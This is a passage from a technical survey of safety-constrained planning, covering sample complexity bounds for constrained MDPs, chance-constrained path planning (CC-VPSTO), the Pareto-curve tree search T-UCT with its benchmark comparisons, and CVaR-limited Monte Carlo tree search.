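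The estimated risk is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs. Suppose a vehicle crashes only if its wheels slip on three steps in a row, each time with probability 0.01, so the risk is one in a million. If the simulation raises the probability of a slip to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or eight millionths, so the estimate still averages one in a million. About 700 runs then give the same accuracy as 100 million runs at the original slip probability.

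To calculate the weights, the planner needs the probabilities of the random events, which an ordinary simulator does not provide. The user also has to know roughly how failures happen. If the changed probabilities make some other kind of failure rarer, most simulations will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

The counts so far apply to a policy that is already fixed. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, asked how many simulator calls it takes to find a good policy for a discounted CMDP with S states and A actions. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. (The paper sets a minimum on a second reward instead of a maximum on cost, but replacing each cost C by 1 − C converts one into the other.)

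An algorithm can aim for relaxed or strict feasibility. Relaxed feasibility requires the policy's expected reward to be within ε of the best feasible reward, and allows its expected cost to exceed the limit d by up to ε. Strict feasibility has the same reward requirement but allows no excess cost. In both cases, the algorithm has a small probability of failing because its samples may be unrepresentative. Both goals limit the average cost across runs, not the cost of each run.

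The difficulty of the strict version depends on the Slater constant,

ζ = d − minπ V_C(π),

which is the slack that the safest policy leaves below the limit. The rover's safe route has no risk, so its slack is 0.05.

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

1. It calls the simulator equally often for every pair of state and action, and uses the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
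2. It loosens the cost limit slightly for relaxed feasibility, or tightens it for strict feasibility.
3. It repeatedly solves the estimated MDP with reward R − λC and adjusts the multiplier λ after each solution.
4. It returns a mixture of the policies from step 3. To use the mixture, the planner draws one of them at random and follows it throughout.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of simulator calls is at most

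SA / ( (1−γ)³ε² ) for relaxed feasibility, and
SA / ( (1−γ)⁵ε²ζ² ) for strict feasibility.

The first bound matches the known minimum for MDPs without constraints, so a safety limit requires essentially no extra samples if small violations are acceptable. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factors in the worst case.

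These factors come from the safety margin. The estimated costs contain errors, so the algorithm has to aim below the limit by at least the size of those errors. Tightening the limit by a margin m reduces the reward by about λm, where λ is the optimal multiplier. The rover's multiplier is 60, so to lose no more than 0.1 in reward, its planner can use a margin of at most about 0.0017 and must estimate the risk to within that margin.

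In general, λ can be as large as about 1/(ζ(1−γ)), by the same bound that CC-POMCP uses, so the margin must be at most about ε(1−γ)ζ to keep the loss of reward below ε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Replacing ε by ε(1−γ)ζ in the relaxed bound gives the strict one.

The strict bound is therefore larger by a factor of 1/((1−γ)²ζ²). With a discount γ of 0.9, this factor is 100 for a slack ζ of 1 and 40,000 for a slack of 0.05. At the largest possible slack, which is 10 for this discount, the factor is 1.

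A small violation can still be large compared with the limit. When γ = 0.9, total costs range from 0 to 10, so ε = 0.05 is small on that scale. But if the limit is also 0.05, relaxed feasibility with this ε permits twice the intended cost. Vaswani and colleagues note that the tolerance for cost can differ from the tolerance for reward, and in such a problem the cost tolerance would have to be much smaller.

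### Several limits, linear models and long-run averages

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extended the algorithm to K cost limits. Its relaxed bound grows by a factor of K and its strict bound by K³, so having three strict limits instead of one multiplies the bound by 27. The paper gives no lower bound, and the cube may result from the method of proof. It cites an earlier strict bound by Bai and colleagues that grows only in proportion to K but has (1−γ)⁶ in the denominator instead of (1−γ)⁵. For γ = 0.9, the earlier bound is smaller when there are four or more limits.

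All these bounds grow with the number of states. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, removed this dependence for problems in which f numbers, called features, describe each pair of state and action, and the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their algorithm samples only a core set of roughly f pairs, chosen so that their features represent all the others well. The bounds are

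f² / ( (1−γ)⁴ε² ) for relaxed feasibility, and
f² / ( (1−γ)⁶ε²ζ² ) for strict feasibility.

These bounds are 100 times smaller than those of Vaswani and colleagues for a million states, ten actions, 100 features and γ = 0.9. The relaxed bound exceeds the known minimum for linear MDPs without constraints by a factor of 1/(1−γ). Liu and colleagues conjecture that the strict bound's dependence on f, ε and ζ cannot be improved. The method can use different MDP solvers, and with one feature per state-action pair it recovers the 2022 bounds. Its savings depend on the linear description being accurate.

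Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, studied limits on the long-run average cost per step instead of the discounted total. Two quantities replace the discount factor. H bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost, beyond the effect of the long-run average. B bounds the expected time before the process settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The bounds are

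SA(B+H) / ε² for relaxed feasibility, and
SA(B+H) / (ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility,

where ζ is now the slack per step. The ratio between them is the same as before. In the discounted example, a total slack of 1 with γ = 0.9 corresponds to a slack of 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is again 100.

The algorithm randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever. Wei and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best plan of this kind. Such a plan also solves Kallenberg's three-state example, where randomising at every step would eventually break the limit.

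They also proved lower bounds for strict feasibility. Any algorithm needs on the order of SAH/(ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case, even if it chooses each simulator call based on earlier results. This bound holds for problems where the process can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. For problems that settle slowly, the lower bound is SAB/(ε²ζ²), but it applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. For these algorithms, the two lower bounds together match the upper bound. The upper bounds also assume a condition that restricts how much discounted totals can vary.

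### Why the bounds do not certify a tree search

A tree search starts from one state and never visits most of the others. The bounds that contain S assume samples from every state, and for the network of 50 servers, sampling each state even once would take about 10¹⁵ calls. The bound for linear models avoids this problem, but its samples come from the core set, not a tree. UCT also uses the results so far to choose where to sample next. The proofs assume a fixed number of independent samples for each state-action pair, so they do not cover the averages in such a tree. Sparse sampling has a guarantee for a single starting state, but only for reward.

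The lower bounds describe the worst case, in which a small difference in any one state could change the best policy. They do not rule out a successful search from a single state, which may need far fewer samples when only a few nearby states matter.

Operators can instead test the planner as a whole by treating it as a fixed policy, running it through complete simulated missions and counting the failures. For a limit of 0.05, they need 59 missions without a failure to be 95% confident that the planner meets it. But the planner has to search before every move. If a mission has 50 moves and each search uses 1,000 simulations, the 59 missions require almost three million simulations. With a limit of one in a million, the test requires about 1.5 × 10¹¹ simulations.

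### Choosing a plan by its sampled risk

Planners usually use the same samples to choose a plan and to estimate its risk, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the rover had 20 routes, each with a true risk of 0.08, and simulated each one 100 times. Each route has an 18% chance of producing at most five crashes and so appearing to meet the limit of 0.05. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 98%. The lowest of the 20 estimates is typically about 0.03, less than half the true risk. A planner that picks the route with the lowest estimate will therefore almost always choose one that appears to meet the limit but breaks it.

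CC-VPSTO, a planner by Brudermüller and colleagues, corrects for this by tightening the limit. It plans a complete path for a robot instead of searching a tree. An optimisation algorithm proposes smooth paths, each defined by a few points, and checks them against N sampled futures, such as N possible positions of an obstacle. A path fails in a future if it collides at any time. The algorithm gives a large penalty to paths that fail in more than k futures, and uses the scores to propose better paths.

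The obvious choice for k is dN, or 5 out of 100 for a limit of 0.05. But a path with a risk just above the limit would then pass about half the time. CC-VPSTO instead sets k to the largest number for which

P( at most k failures in N futures, if the true risk is d ) ≤ δ.

The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so k is easy to compute. With d = 0.05, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, k is 1. A path chosen without looking at the samples then has at most a 5% chance of passing if its true risk is above the limit. In the example with 20 routes, the chance that at least one passes drops from 98% to less than 5%.

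Safe plans are also less likely to pass this test. The coast, which has a risk of 0.04, passes 9% of the time with 100 crossings and about 40% with 1,000. It needs about 4,600 crossings to pass 95% of the time.

Brudermüller and colleagues tested the tightened limit on a robot that had to pass one obstacle whose position was uncertain. They planned 100,000 paths for each setting and measured the risk of every path on 10,000 new samples.

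| Limit | Samples | Highest sampled risk allowed | Average risk on new samples | Paths over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.4% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 100 | 13.0% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 17.8% | 17.9% | 5.7% |

In the first row, the chosen paths collided in at most 1% of the futures used to plan them, but in 2.2% of new ones. This bias almost disappeared with 1,000 samples. The share of paths over the limit stayed close to the intended 5%, probably because there are few really different ways past a single obstacle.

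The correction worked less well when the obstacle's position followed a distribution with three separate peaks. With 200 samples and a risk limit of 10%, 22.8% of 1,000 planned paths exceeded the limit, according to a 2025 version of the paper by Brudermüller and colleagues. (Another version gives 2.28%, which is impossible because it would mean 22.8 paths.) The average risk was 8.6%, still below the limit.

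The tightened limit is a heuristic because the 5% applies to each unsafe path separately, but the optimiser compares many paths. If the rover's 20 routes all had risks just above 0.05, at least one would pass more than half the time. Brudermüller and colleagues also derived a stricter threshold that holds for all paths at once. By their formula, a robot avoiding one round obstacle in the plane would need about 33,000 samples before any path could pass a 5% limit, even one with no sampled collisions.

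A solution that requires fewer samples is to choose the path first and then test it on new ones. Since the path does not depend on these samples, an unsafe path passes with probability at most δ. The probability that a path which has passed is unsafe also depends on how many unsafe paths the planner submits. If the planner keeps submitting new paths until one passes, an unsafe path becomes more likely to be accepted. With ten unsafe paths and δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. Dividing δ by ten keeps this chance to at most 5%, but then no path can pass a test of 100 samples at a collision limit of 5%, even if none of the samples contains a collision. Brudermüller and colleagues suggest that a robot with little time should limit the number of attempts and switch to a backup controller if none succeeds.

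CC-VPSTO was also run on robots that replan several times a second. In simulations with four or five moving obstacles, it used 100 samples for each plan and had no collisions in 1,000 runs per environment when the limit was 5%. By the rule for clean runs, this puts the collision rate in each environment below about 0.3%. The robot planned five seconds ahead but followed each plan for only a quarter of a second, so it could usually avoid dangers later in the plan by replanning. This extra safety is not guaranteed, because the limit applies to each plan separately and not to the whole trip.

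## Recording the trade-off between reward and cost at every node, 2024 to 2025

When a planner can run only a few hundred simulations before each move, its choice of which futures to simulate matters. In CC-POMCP, this choice depends on the multiplier λ, a single weight on cost that applies throughout the tree. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a wrong λ leads to poor samples as well as a poor decision. For the rover, the correct value is 60. At λ = 20, most simulations go through the gap, and at λ = 70, most take the safe route. The best plan uses the two routes equally, so until λ settles, the search simulates one route too often.

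RAMCP has no multiplier, but its linear program can work only with the futures that a search for reward alone happened to sample.

Kurečka and colleagues' planner, Threshold UCT (T-UCT), stores a curve at every node of the tree. The curve gives the best reward found so far for each level of cost. The planner uses it to look up the right trade-off for whatever budget remains.

### The Pareto curve of a node

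A pair (c, r) is achievable from a history h if some policy has an expected future cost of at most c and an expected future reward of at least r. The Pareto curve of h is the upper edge of the set of achievable pairs. Policies can randomise, so any mixture of two achievable pairs is also achievable, and the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points. In a finite MDP, the curve consists of finitely many straight segments, so the planner only has to store the corners.

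The rover's curve has two corners, the safe route at (0, 4) and the gap at (0.10, 10). The coast, at (0.04, 6), lies below the segment joining them.

The slope of a segment is a value of the multiplier λ, which for the rover is 6/0.10 = 60. A single λ selects one corner of the curve, or a whole segment if λ equals that segment's slope. The full curve gives the solution for every λ and every cost limit.

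Let Par(h) be the set of corners for history h, and Par(h,a) the set for taking action a after h. They satisfy a version of the Bellman equation:

Par(h) = prune( ⋃ₐ Par(h,a) ),
Par(h,a) = prune( Σₛ′ P(s′|h,a) [ (c, r) + (γ_c, γ_r) · Par(has′) ] ).

Here c and r are the cost and reward of the step to s′, and each has its own discount factor. Adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other. Pruning removes a point if another point, or a mixture of other points, has equal or lower cost and equal or higher reward.

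### Combining two curves

The rover with a camera is an example. Its camera reports "firm" with probability 0.76 and "loose" otherwise. A lost rover again earns nothing. Each entry below gives a route's risk and expected reward after the report.

| Report | Safe | Coast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0; 4 | 0.04; 6 | 0.026; 10.8 |
| Loose | 0; 4 | 0.04; 6 | 0.333; 7.4 |

If the camera reports "firm", the gap route has a higher reward and a lower cost than the coast route, so the planner prunes the coast. If it reports "loose", all three routes are corners of the trade-off curve. To get the curve before the camera reports, the planner multiplies each corner's reward and cost by the probability of its report, then adds each "firm" corner to each "loose" corner.

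| After "firm" | After "loose" | Risk | Reward | Corner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Safe | Coast | 0.010 | 4.48 | No |
| Safe | Gap | 0.080 | 4.82 | No |
| Gap | Safe | 0.020 | 9.18 | Yes |
| Gap | Coast | 0.030 | 9.66 | Yes |
| Gap | Gap | 0.100 | 10.00 | Yes |

The operators' limit of 0.05 falls between the last two corners. Mixing them so the risk is exactly 0.05 gives a weight of 0.29 to the riskier corner and a reward of 9.76. The rover then takes the gap after "firm". After "loose", it takes the gap 29% of the time and the coast otherwise. The best deterministic policy earns 9.66.

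The combined curve joins the segments of the two original curves from steepest to flattest, each scaled by the probability of its report. The steepest segment is the switch from the safe route to the gap after "firm", which earns about 259 units of reward per unit of risk. The switch from the safe route to the coast after "loose" is next, at 50, and the switch from the coast to the gap is last, at about 5. Moving along the curve therefore uses the budget first where it brings the most reward per unit of risk.

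### Convex-hull tree search

In 2008, Barrett and Narayanan proposed a form of value iteration that uses such curves for problems with several kinds of reward. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) applied the method to tree search for problems with random outcomes.

They show why one average per node is not enough with an example that has two kinds of reward. One action earns (0, 4), another earns (4, 0), and a third leads to a state where the planner can choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If the search tries both choices equally often, the third action has an average of (3, 3). A planner that maximizes only the second kind of reward would then pick the first action, which earns 4, although the third could have earned 6. Averaging costs had made Jamgochian and colleagues' planners too cautious for the same reason.

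Convex-hull tree search is designed to learn the whole trade-off curve at the root, with no cost limit, for a user who may decide later how much each objective matters. Before each simulation, the planner draws a random set of weights for the objectives and selects actions that do well under them. It keeps separate averages for groups of similar weights and adds smaller groups where it has enough samples to tell them apart.

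Painter and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a submarine looks for treasure, and deeper treasure is worth more but takes longer to reach. Across 100,000 simulations on a grid with seven columns, the average loss per simulation kept shrinking under their selection rule but not under three rules adapted from earlier work. On grids with 40 or more columns, the search recovered more of the curve than exact value iteration when each was allowed 25,000 curve updates.

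*MoFlow* (2026), which searches for good workflows for language models, builds on this method. It notes that an older approach, which stored a single curve at the root, could not express trade-offs that exist only in one part of the tree.

A planner with a cost limit needs only the part of the curve near its remaining budget. T-UCT updates its curves much as convex-hull tree search does, but uses the budget to guide the search.

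### One simulation of T-UCT

Each simulation starts at the root with a copy of the current budget b.

1. At each node, the planner adds an exploration bonus to every corner of every action's curve. The bonus raises the reward and lowers the cost by an amount proportional to √( ln N(h) / (N(h,a) + 1) ), scaled to the range of values at that node.
2. It merges and prunes the curves and finds the two corners whose costs are closest to b, one at or below it (c_low) and one above it (c_high). It takes the action that belongs to c_high with probability (b − c_low)/(c_high − c_low), and otherwise the action that belongs to c_low.
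3. It draws an outcome, updates b and moves to the next node.
4. At a new leaf, it runs a rollout and stores the resulting pair of cost and reward, together with the pair (0, 0).
5. On the way back to the root, it recalculates the curve of every node on the path.

If every corner has a cost above b, the planner takes the action with the lowest cost. If no corner does, it takes the action with the highest reward. When time runs out, it applies the same rules at the root without the bonus.

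For the rover without a camera, pruning removes the coast. The limit of 0.05 lies between the safe route's 0 and the gap's 0.10, so T-UCT chooses the gap with probability 0.05/0.10 = 1/2 and the safe route otherwise. Apart from exploration, about half of all simulations then take each route, whereas under ordinary UCT only about six of 10,000 took the safe route. If the operators changed the limit, T-UCT could compute the new probabilities from the same curve.

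Using the pair (0, 0) at a leaf means assuming that the planner could stop there with no further reward or cost. This prevents the search from rejecting a branch just because a poor rollout ran into danger. But it can also make an unfinished tree look safer than it is, because any cost beyond an unexplored leaf is counted as zero.

T-UCT uses exact outcome probabilities if it has them and observed frequencies if it has only a simulator. With only a simulator, storing curves does not help with failures that no simulation has produced, so after a few lucky crossings T-UCT would take the gap every time.

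### Dividing the budget

After the planner acts, it must compute the remaining budget. T-UCT does this in two stages, first for the action drawn and then for the outcome.

If the planner mixed two actions, the action it drew gets a budget equal to the cost at that action's corner. In the rover example, the budget after the coin toss is 0.10 for the gap and 0 for the safe route, the same as under CC-POMCP's rule. If the planner chose a single action without mixing, that action keeps the whole budget.

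The second stage divides this amount among the possible outcomes. Normally it is the cost of some point on the action's curve, and that point is a weighted sum of one point from each outcome's curve. Each outcome gets the cost of its own point. With the camera, the rover's budget of 0.05 becomes 0.026 after "firm" and 0.125 after "loose", since

0.76 × 0.026 + 0.24 × 0.125 ≈ 0.05.

The budget can also be larger than the cost of any point on the curve. T-UCT then divides the surplus among the possible outcomes. Discarding it would lose no reward if the curve were accurate, but if the cost estimates are too low, it would restrict the planner unnecessarily later on. An outcome with predicted cost cₜ gets a share proportional to B − cₜ, where B is an upper limit on the total cost of any run. For example, with two equally likely outcomes with predicted costs of 0 and 0.04, a budget of 0.05 and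 B = 1, the expected cost is 0.02 and the surplus is 0.03. Adding each outcome's share to its predicted cost gives budgets of about 0.031 and 0.069.

In the remaining case, even the lowest-cost plan exceeds the budget. T-UCT then divides the whole shortfall by the probability of the outcome that occurs and subtracts the result from that outcome's lowest cost to get the new budget. If two equally likely outcomes both have a lowest cost of 0.04 and the budget is 0.03, the shortfall is 0.01 and the new budget is 0.04 − 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The planner stays as cautious as it can, and if later searches find plans with lower costs, it has to make up for the excess before it can take new risks.

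### Two requirements for a budget update

Kurečka and colleagues use two requirements to judge an update rule. One is that the budget must not grow on average:

b ≥ E[ c + γ_c b′ ],

where c is the cost of the step, b′ is the new budget, and the average runs over the draw of the action and its outcome. The other is that, if the old budget was achievable, every outcome must receive a budget that some policy can meet from there. T-UCT's rule satisfies both according to its own estimates of the curves and probabilities.

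CC-POMCP's rule can leave an outcome with too little. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, the cost limit is 0.5 and the only sensible action has two equally likely outcomes. In one of them, a cost of 1 is unavoidable. In the other, the planner can earn reward by incurring cost. The unavoidable cost already adds 0.5 to the average, so the planner can afford no cost at all in the other outcome. CC-POMCP's formula carries a budget of 0.5 into both. Where the planner has a choice, it spends the 0.5, and the expected cost is

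0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

This is Haviv's difficulty again.

The same formula can also leave part of the risk budget unused. In the camera example, it would allow a risk of 0.05 after either report. The rover needs only 0.026 after "firm", but after "loose" it could take the gap only about 3% of the time, instead of 29%. The overall risk would be 0.032, well under the limit.

Lee and colleagues do describe a budget that depends on the outcome. They say that in a tree search the new limit should be the policy's expected cost from the node the process has reached, which the planner can look up by following the action and the observation. However, their pseudocode uses the formula that ignores the observation, and Kurečka and colleagues criticize that formula.

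RAMCP can break the other requirement. In Kurečka and colleagues' experiments, its budget sometimes grew until the planner was in effect ignoring the limit. RAMCP's linear program assigns each outcome a share of the risk, and those shares average to no more than the limit. But the pseudocode in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* makes an exception when the search has found no successful history. RAMCP then skips the linear program, takes the action with the highest estimated reward and sets the risk limit to 1 for every outcome. A limit of 0.05, for example, is lost for the rest of the run. This does not contradict RAMCP's theorem, which gives no guarantee when the bound at the root is 1.

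Kurečka and colleagues do not say which step caused the growth they observed. They adapted RAMCP to limit expected cost instead of a failure probability, so the cause may have been different. They mention that the growth happened often in a task where costs are easy to underestimate.

### A theorem about cost

Kurečka and colleagues proved that if some policy satisfies the cost limit d, then for every ε > 0 there is a number n such that T-UCT's expected cost is at most d + ε when it runs n simulations before each action.

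The proof starts from the exploration bonus, which makes the search keep revisiting every possible history, so the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. Once they are close enough, the two requirements also hold almost exactly in the real process. The proof then works backwards from the last of T steps to show that each step adds at most ε/T to the expected cost. (The full proof uses only half of ε for this and reserves the other half for the small chance that the estimates are still bad.) The proof does not depend on the 2006 analysis of UCT, which has a gap that affects several other planners.

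The theorem does not give a value for n, and the argument requires the search to visit every history many times. With four actions and 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of actions alone. In the experiments, T-UCT ran roughly 90 to 1,050 simulations per decision, so the theorem does not show how safe it was in them. The theorem also covers only cost, so a planner that never did anything would satisfy it in any problem where doing nothing incurs no cost.

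### Mazes and Manhattan

To compare T-UCT with CC-POMCP and RAMCP, Kurečka and colleagues built all three on shared code. The agent can fully observe the state in every task.

- In *Avoid*, a robot collects gold in a maze, and sometimes slides sideways when it moves. A trap destroys the robot with some probability, at a cost of 1, so the expected cost is the probability of losing the robot.
- *SoftAvoid* uses the same mazes, but each step onto a trap has a small fixed cost and the run continues.
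- In *Manhattan*, a vehicle drives through a street network with 250 junctions, where travel times follow real traffic data. Eight places request maintenance from time to time, and the vehicle can accept or refuse. Reaching the place of an accepted job earns 1, and arriving late costs 0.1.

The small mazes are 6 by 6 squares with about 1,000 states, and the large ones are 25 by 25 squares with about 10¹⁷ states. *Manhattan* has about 10²¹ states. The tests covered 1,144 configurations on small mazes, 2,304 on large ones and 600 on *Manhattan*. The configurations differed in map, cost limit and other settings, and each had 300 runs.

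Kurečka and colleagues used two measures of whether a configuration was satisfied. The mean measure requires the average cost of the 300 runs to be within the limit. The weaker measure requires a statistical test to rule out, at the 5% level, a true expected cost more than 0.05 above the limit. For each task, the table gives the percentage of configurations satisfied by the mean measure, then the percentage satisfied by the weaker one, at the longest planning time.

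| Task | Time per decision | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 25 ms | 78; 87 | 59; 64 | 69; 79 |
| SoftAvoid, small | 25 ms | 96; 99 | 92; 97 | 70; 90 |
| Avoid, large | 50 ms | 76; 94 | 77; 94 | 40; 59 |
| SoftAvoid, large | 50 ms | 81; 100 | 91; 100 | 52; 67 |
| Manhattan | 500 ms | 74; 100 | 94; 100 | 25; 45 |

CC-POMCP met the limit more often than T-UCT on *Manhattan*, but it did so by refusing almost every job, and T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. In the large mazes, too, CC-POMCP was safe mainly because it acted extremely cautiously.

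The mean measure favours such caution. T-UCT tries to use the whole budget, and a policy whose true expected cost is exactly at the limit will have a sample average above it about half the time by chance. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that T-UCT broke the limit in a quarter of the configurations. But the weaker test allows a generous slack of 0.05. On *Manhattan*, that is the cost of one extra late job in every two runs. In *Avoid*, it is an extra 5% chance of losing the robot, and some configurations had a limit of zero.

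RAMCP met the cost limit in far fewer configurations than T-UCT. Where both met it, RAMCP earned about as much reward in most configurations, but notably less in large *SoftAvoid* mazes. The three planners did about equally well when the limit was zero, but RAMCP fell behind as the limit rose. Kurečka and colleagues explain that RAMCP could detect whether a plan had any cost, but could not estimate how much. In *SoftAvoid*, where reward and cost are not directly related, searching for reward alone also represents the available trade-offs poorly.

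### The price of storing curves

Recalculating a curve takes longer than updating an average, so T-UCT runs fewer simulations in the same time. In the small *Avoid* mazes, with a time limit of 10 ms, it completed 324 simulations per decision, compared with 954 for CC-POMCP and 2,580 for RAMCP. RAMCP overran the limit, using about 26 ms, because its linear program made its time hard to control. In the large *Avoid* mazes at 50 ms, T-UCT completed 1,017, CC-POMCP 2,634 and RAMCP 1,378. On *Manhattan* the three planners were close, at 387, 349 and 427 respectively, probably because its slow simulator takes up most of the time.

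When time is very short, running fewer simulations can make T-UCT less safe. In the large *Avoid* mazes, with only 10 ms per decision, T-UCT satisfied the constraint in 49% of configurations by the mean measure and 78% under the weaker test, compared with 73% and 92% for CC-POMCP. T-UCT caught up at 50 ms. The optimistic pair (0, 0) at every leaf may partly explain the gap at 10 ms, since it has the most influence when the tree is small.

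Painter and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation needed for curve updates. If a node's curve does not change after a simulation, the planner can skip updating the nodes above it, because their curves will not change. It can share one node between different paths that lead to the same state. When planning in advance, it can mark parts of the tree whose curves have converged and stop searching them.

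T-UCT is also limited to one kind of cost. With two, the curve at each node would become a surface, which can have many more corners. In CC-POMCP, each additional kind of cost only adds a multiplier.

The experiments also don't show how close T-UCT comes to the best possible reward. Kurečka and colleagues called T-UCT's trade-offs in the small mazes nearly optimal in a 2024 preprint, but dropped that claim from the version published in 2025. Those mazes have about 1,000 states, few enough to solve the exact linear program, which would give the optimum for comparison.

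## Limiting the worst outcomes, 2025 to 2026

A certain cost of 1 and a 1% chance of a cost of 100 have the same expected cost, so a limit on expected cost allows both or neither. In the worst 5% of runs, however, the certain cost still averages 1, while the gamble averages 20, because it costs 100 in a fifth of those runs and nothing in the rest. This average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure adopted from finance. Unlike a chance constraint, it accounts for the size of the harm.

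### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let Z be the total cost of a run. The value-at-risk at level α is the cost that a fraction α of runs stay within:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α.

CVaR averages this quantity over all levels above α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/(1−α)) ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, for u from α to 1.

At level 0.95, the gamble has a value-at-risk of 0, because 99% of runs cost nothing, and a CVaR of 20.

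CVaR is never below value-at-risk, so a policy with CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d exceeds a cost of d with probability at most 1−α. For a single failure with cost 1 and probability p, CVaR is p/(1−α), up to a maximum of 1. At level 0.9, the rover's safe route has a CVaR of 0, the coast 0.4 and the gap 1. The operators' limit of 0.05 on the failure probability is the same as a CVaR limit of 0.5, so CVaR adds nothing for them. It helps when costs vary in size, for example if a crossing can either scratch a wheel or destroy the rover.

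Two cost distributions with the same CVaR can still differ within the tail. A 0.01% chance of a cost of 10,000 also has a mean of 1 and a CVaR of 20 at level 0.95.

### Why the tail does not split into steps

Planning with CVaR is older than its use in tree search. Bäuerle and Ott studied MDPs with this criterion in 2011, Chow and Ghavamzadeh used CVaR as a constraint in 2014, and Chow, Tamar and colleagues applied it to the total cost of a run in 2015. All three studies had to deal with CVaR not satisfying the ordinary Bellman equation.

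Suppose a mission enters a dangerous region with probability 0.1, and a mission in that region incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.1. One mission in 100 therefore costs 100, and the static CVaR at level 0.9, which is the average total cost of the worst tenth of missions, is 10. A planner that works backwards and applies CVaR at each step gets 100 instead. Inside the region, the worst tenth of outcomes costs 100, and at the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is entering the region. This result is the nested CVaR, which here averages over the worst tenth of the worst tenth. To get the static CVaR, the planner would have to use a plain average inside the region, because the missions that enter it already make up the worst tenth.

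The right level in a state therefore depends on what else could have happened. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, note that a Bellman equation for static CVaR has to track the whole distribution of the total. A standard formula offers a way around this:

CVaR_α(Z) = minᵥ { v + E[max(0, Z − v)]/(1−α) }.

For a fixed v, the expectation is an ordinary expected cost, incurred at the end of the run. An MDP can include it if the state records the cost so far, but this enlarges the state space, and the planner must also search for the best v.

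Randomising causes another difficulty, because a random choice between two plans can have a higher CVaR than either plan. Suppose one plan always costs 10, and another has a 1% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. At level 0.9, both have a CVaR of 10. A coin toss between them costs 100 in 0.5% of runs and 10 in half of them, so its CVaR is (0.005 × 100 + 0.095 × 10)/0.1 = 14.5. The second plan's worst tenth consists mostly of runs that cost nothing, and the coin toss replaces these with runs that cost 10.

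Any mixture of plans that meet a limit on expected cost also meets that limit, but this mixture breaks the CVaR limit of 10. The linear programming argument that the duality gap is zero therefore no longer applies. The same thing happens when chance, rather than the planner, selects the branch. Pariente and Indelman prove that the CVaR before an outcome is known is at least the average of the CVaRs afterwards, and in this example it is higher than both of the later CVaRs.

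### CVaR-MCTS

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan developed two tree searches with a CVaR limit in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, published in August 2025. The basic version, CVaR-MCTS, maximises expected reward while keeping the static CVaR of total cost within d. In each state s, it selects the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + β_R w(s,a) − λₛ [ Ĉ(s,a) + β_C w(s,a) − Bₛ ], where w(s,a) = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ).

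Here Ĉ(s,a) is the estimated CVaR, Bₛ is the remaining budget and λₛ is a multiplier for that state. After each simulation, the search updates

λₛ ← max{ 0, λₛ + η(Ĉ − Bₛ) } and Bₛ ← Bₛ − Ĉ(s,a),

with a step size η and a multiplier that starts at zero. The budget is the same for every action in a state, so it affects the choice only through λₛ.

One exploration term raises the estimated reward of a rarely tried action, and the other raises its estimated cost. The proofs set both constants to √2, so the terms cancel when λₛ = 1. When λₛ is larger, the search avoids rarely tried actions, so it may not retry an action that did badly early on by chance.

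Estimating the tail is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues describe updating λₛ with a CVaR estimate from a single simulated run. The CVaR of one number is the number itself, so for the gamble these estimates average 1 instead of 20. More runs reduce the error, but the estimate remains too low on average. With 20 runs at level 0.95, the estimate is the highest of the 20 costs, which averages 18.2 for the gamble. The proof that λₛ converges assumes no such bias.

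### 148,000 visits per node

The safety theorem for CVaR-MCTS covers costs between 0 and 1. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ, once the number of visits to each node satisfies

N ≥ ( 2β_C² / (1−α)² ) × ln(2K/δ) / ε².

K is the number of cost limits, and β_C² = 2. For one limit, level 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives

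(4/0.01) × (3.69/0.01) ≈ 148,000 visits.

Level 0.99 would take 100 times as many, almost 15 million. Nodes deep in a tree rarely get anywhere near these numbers.

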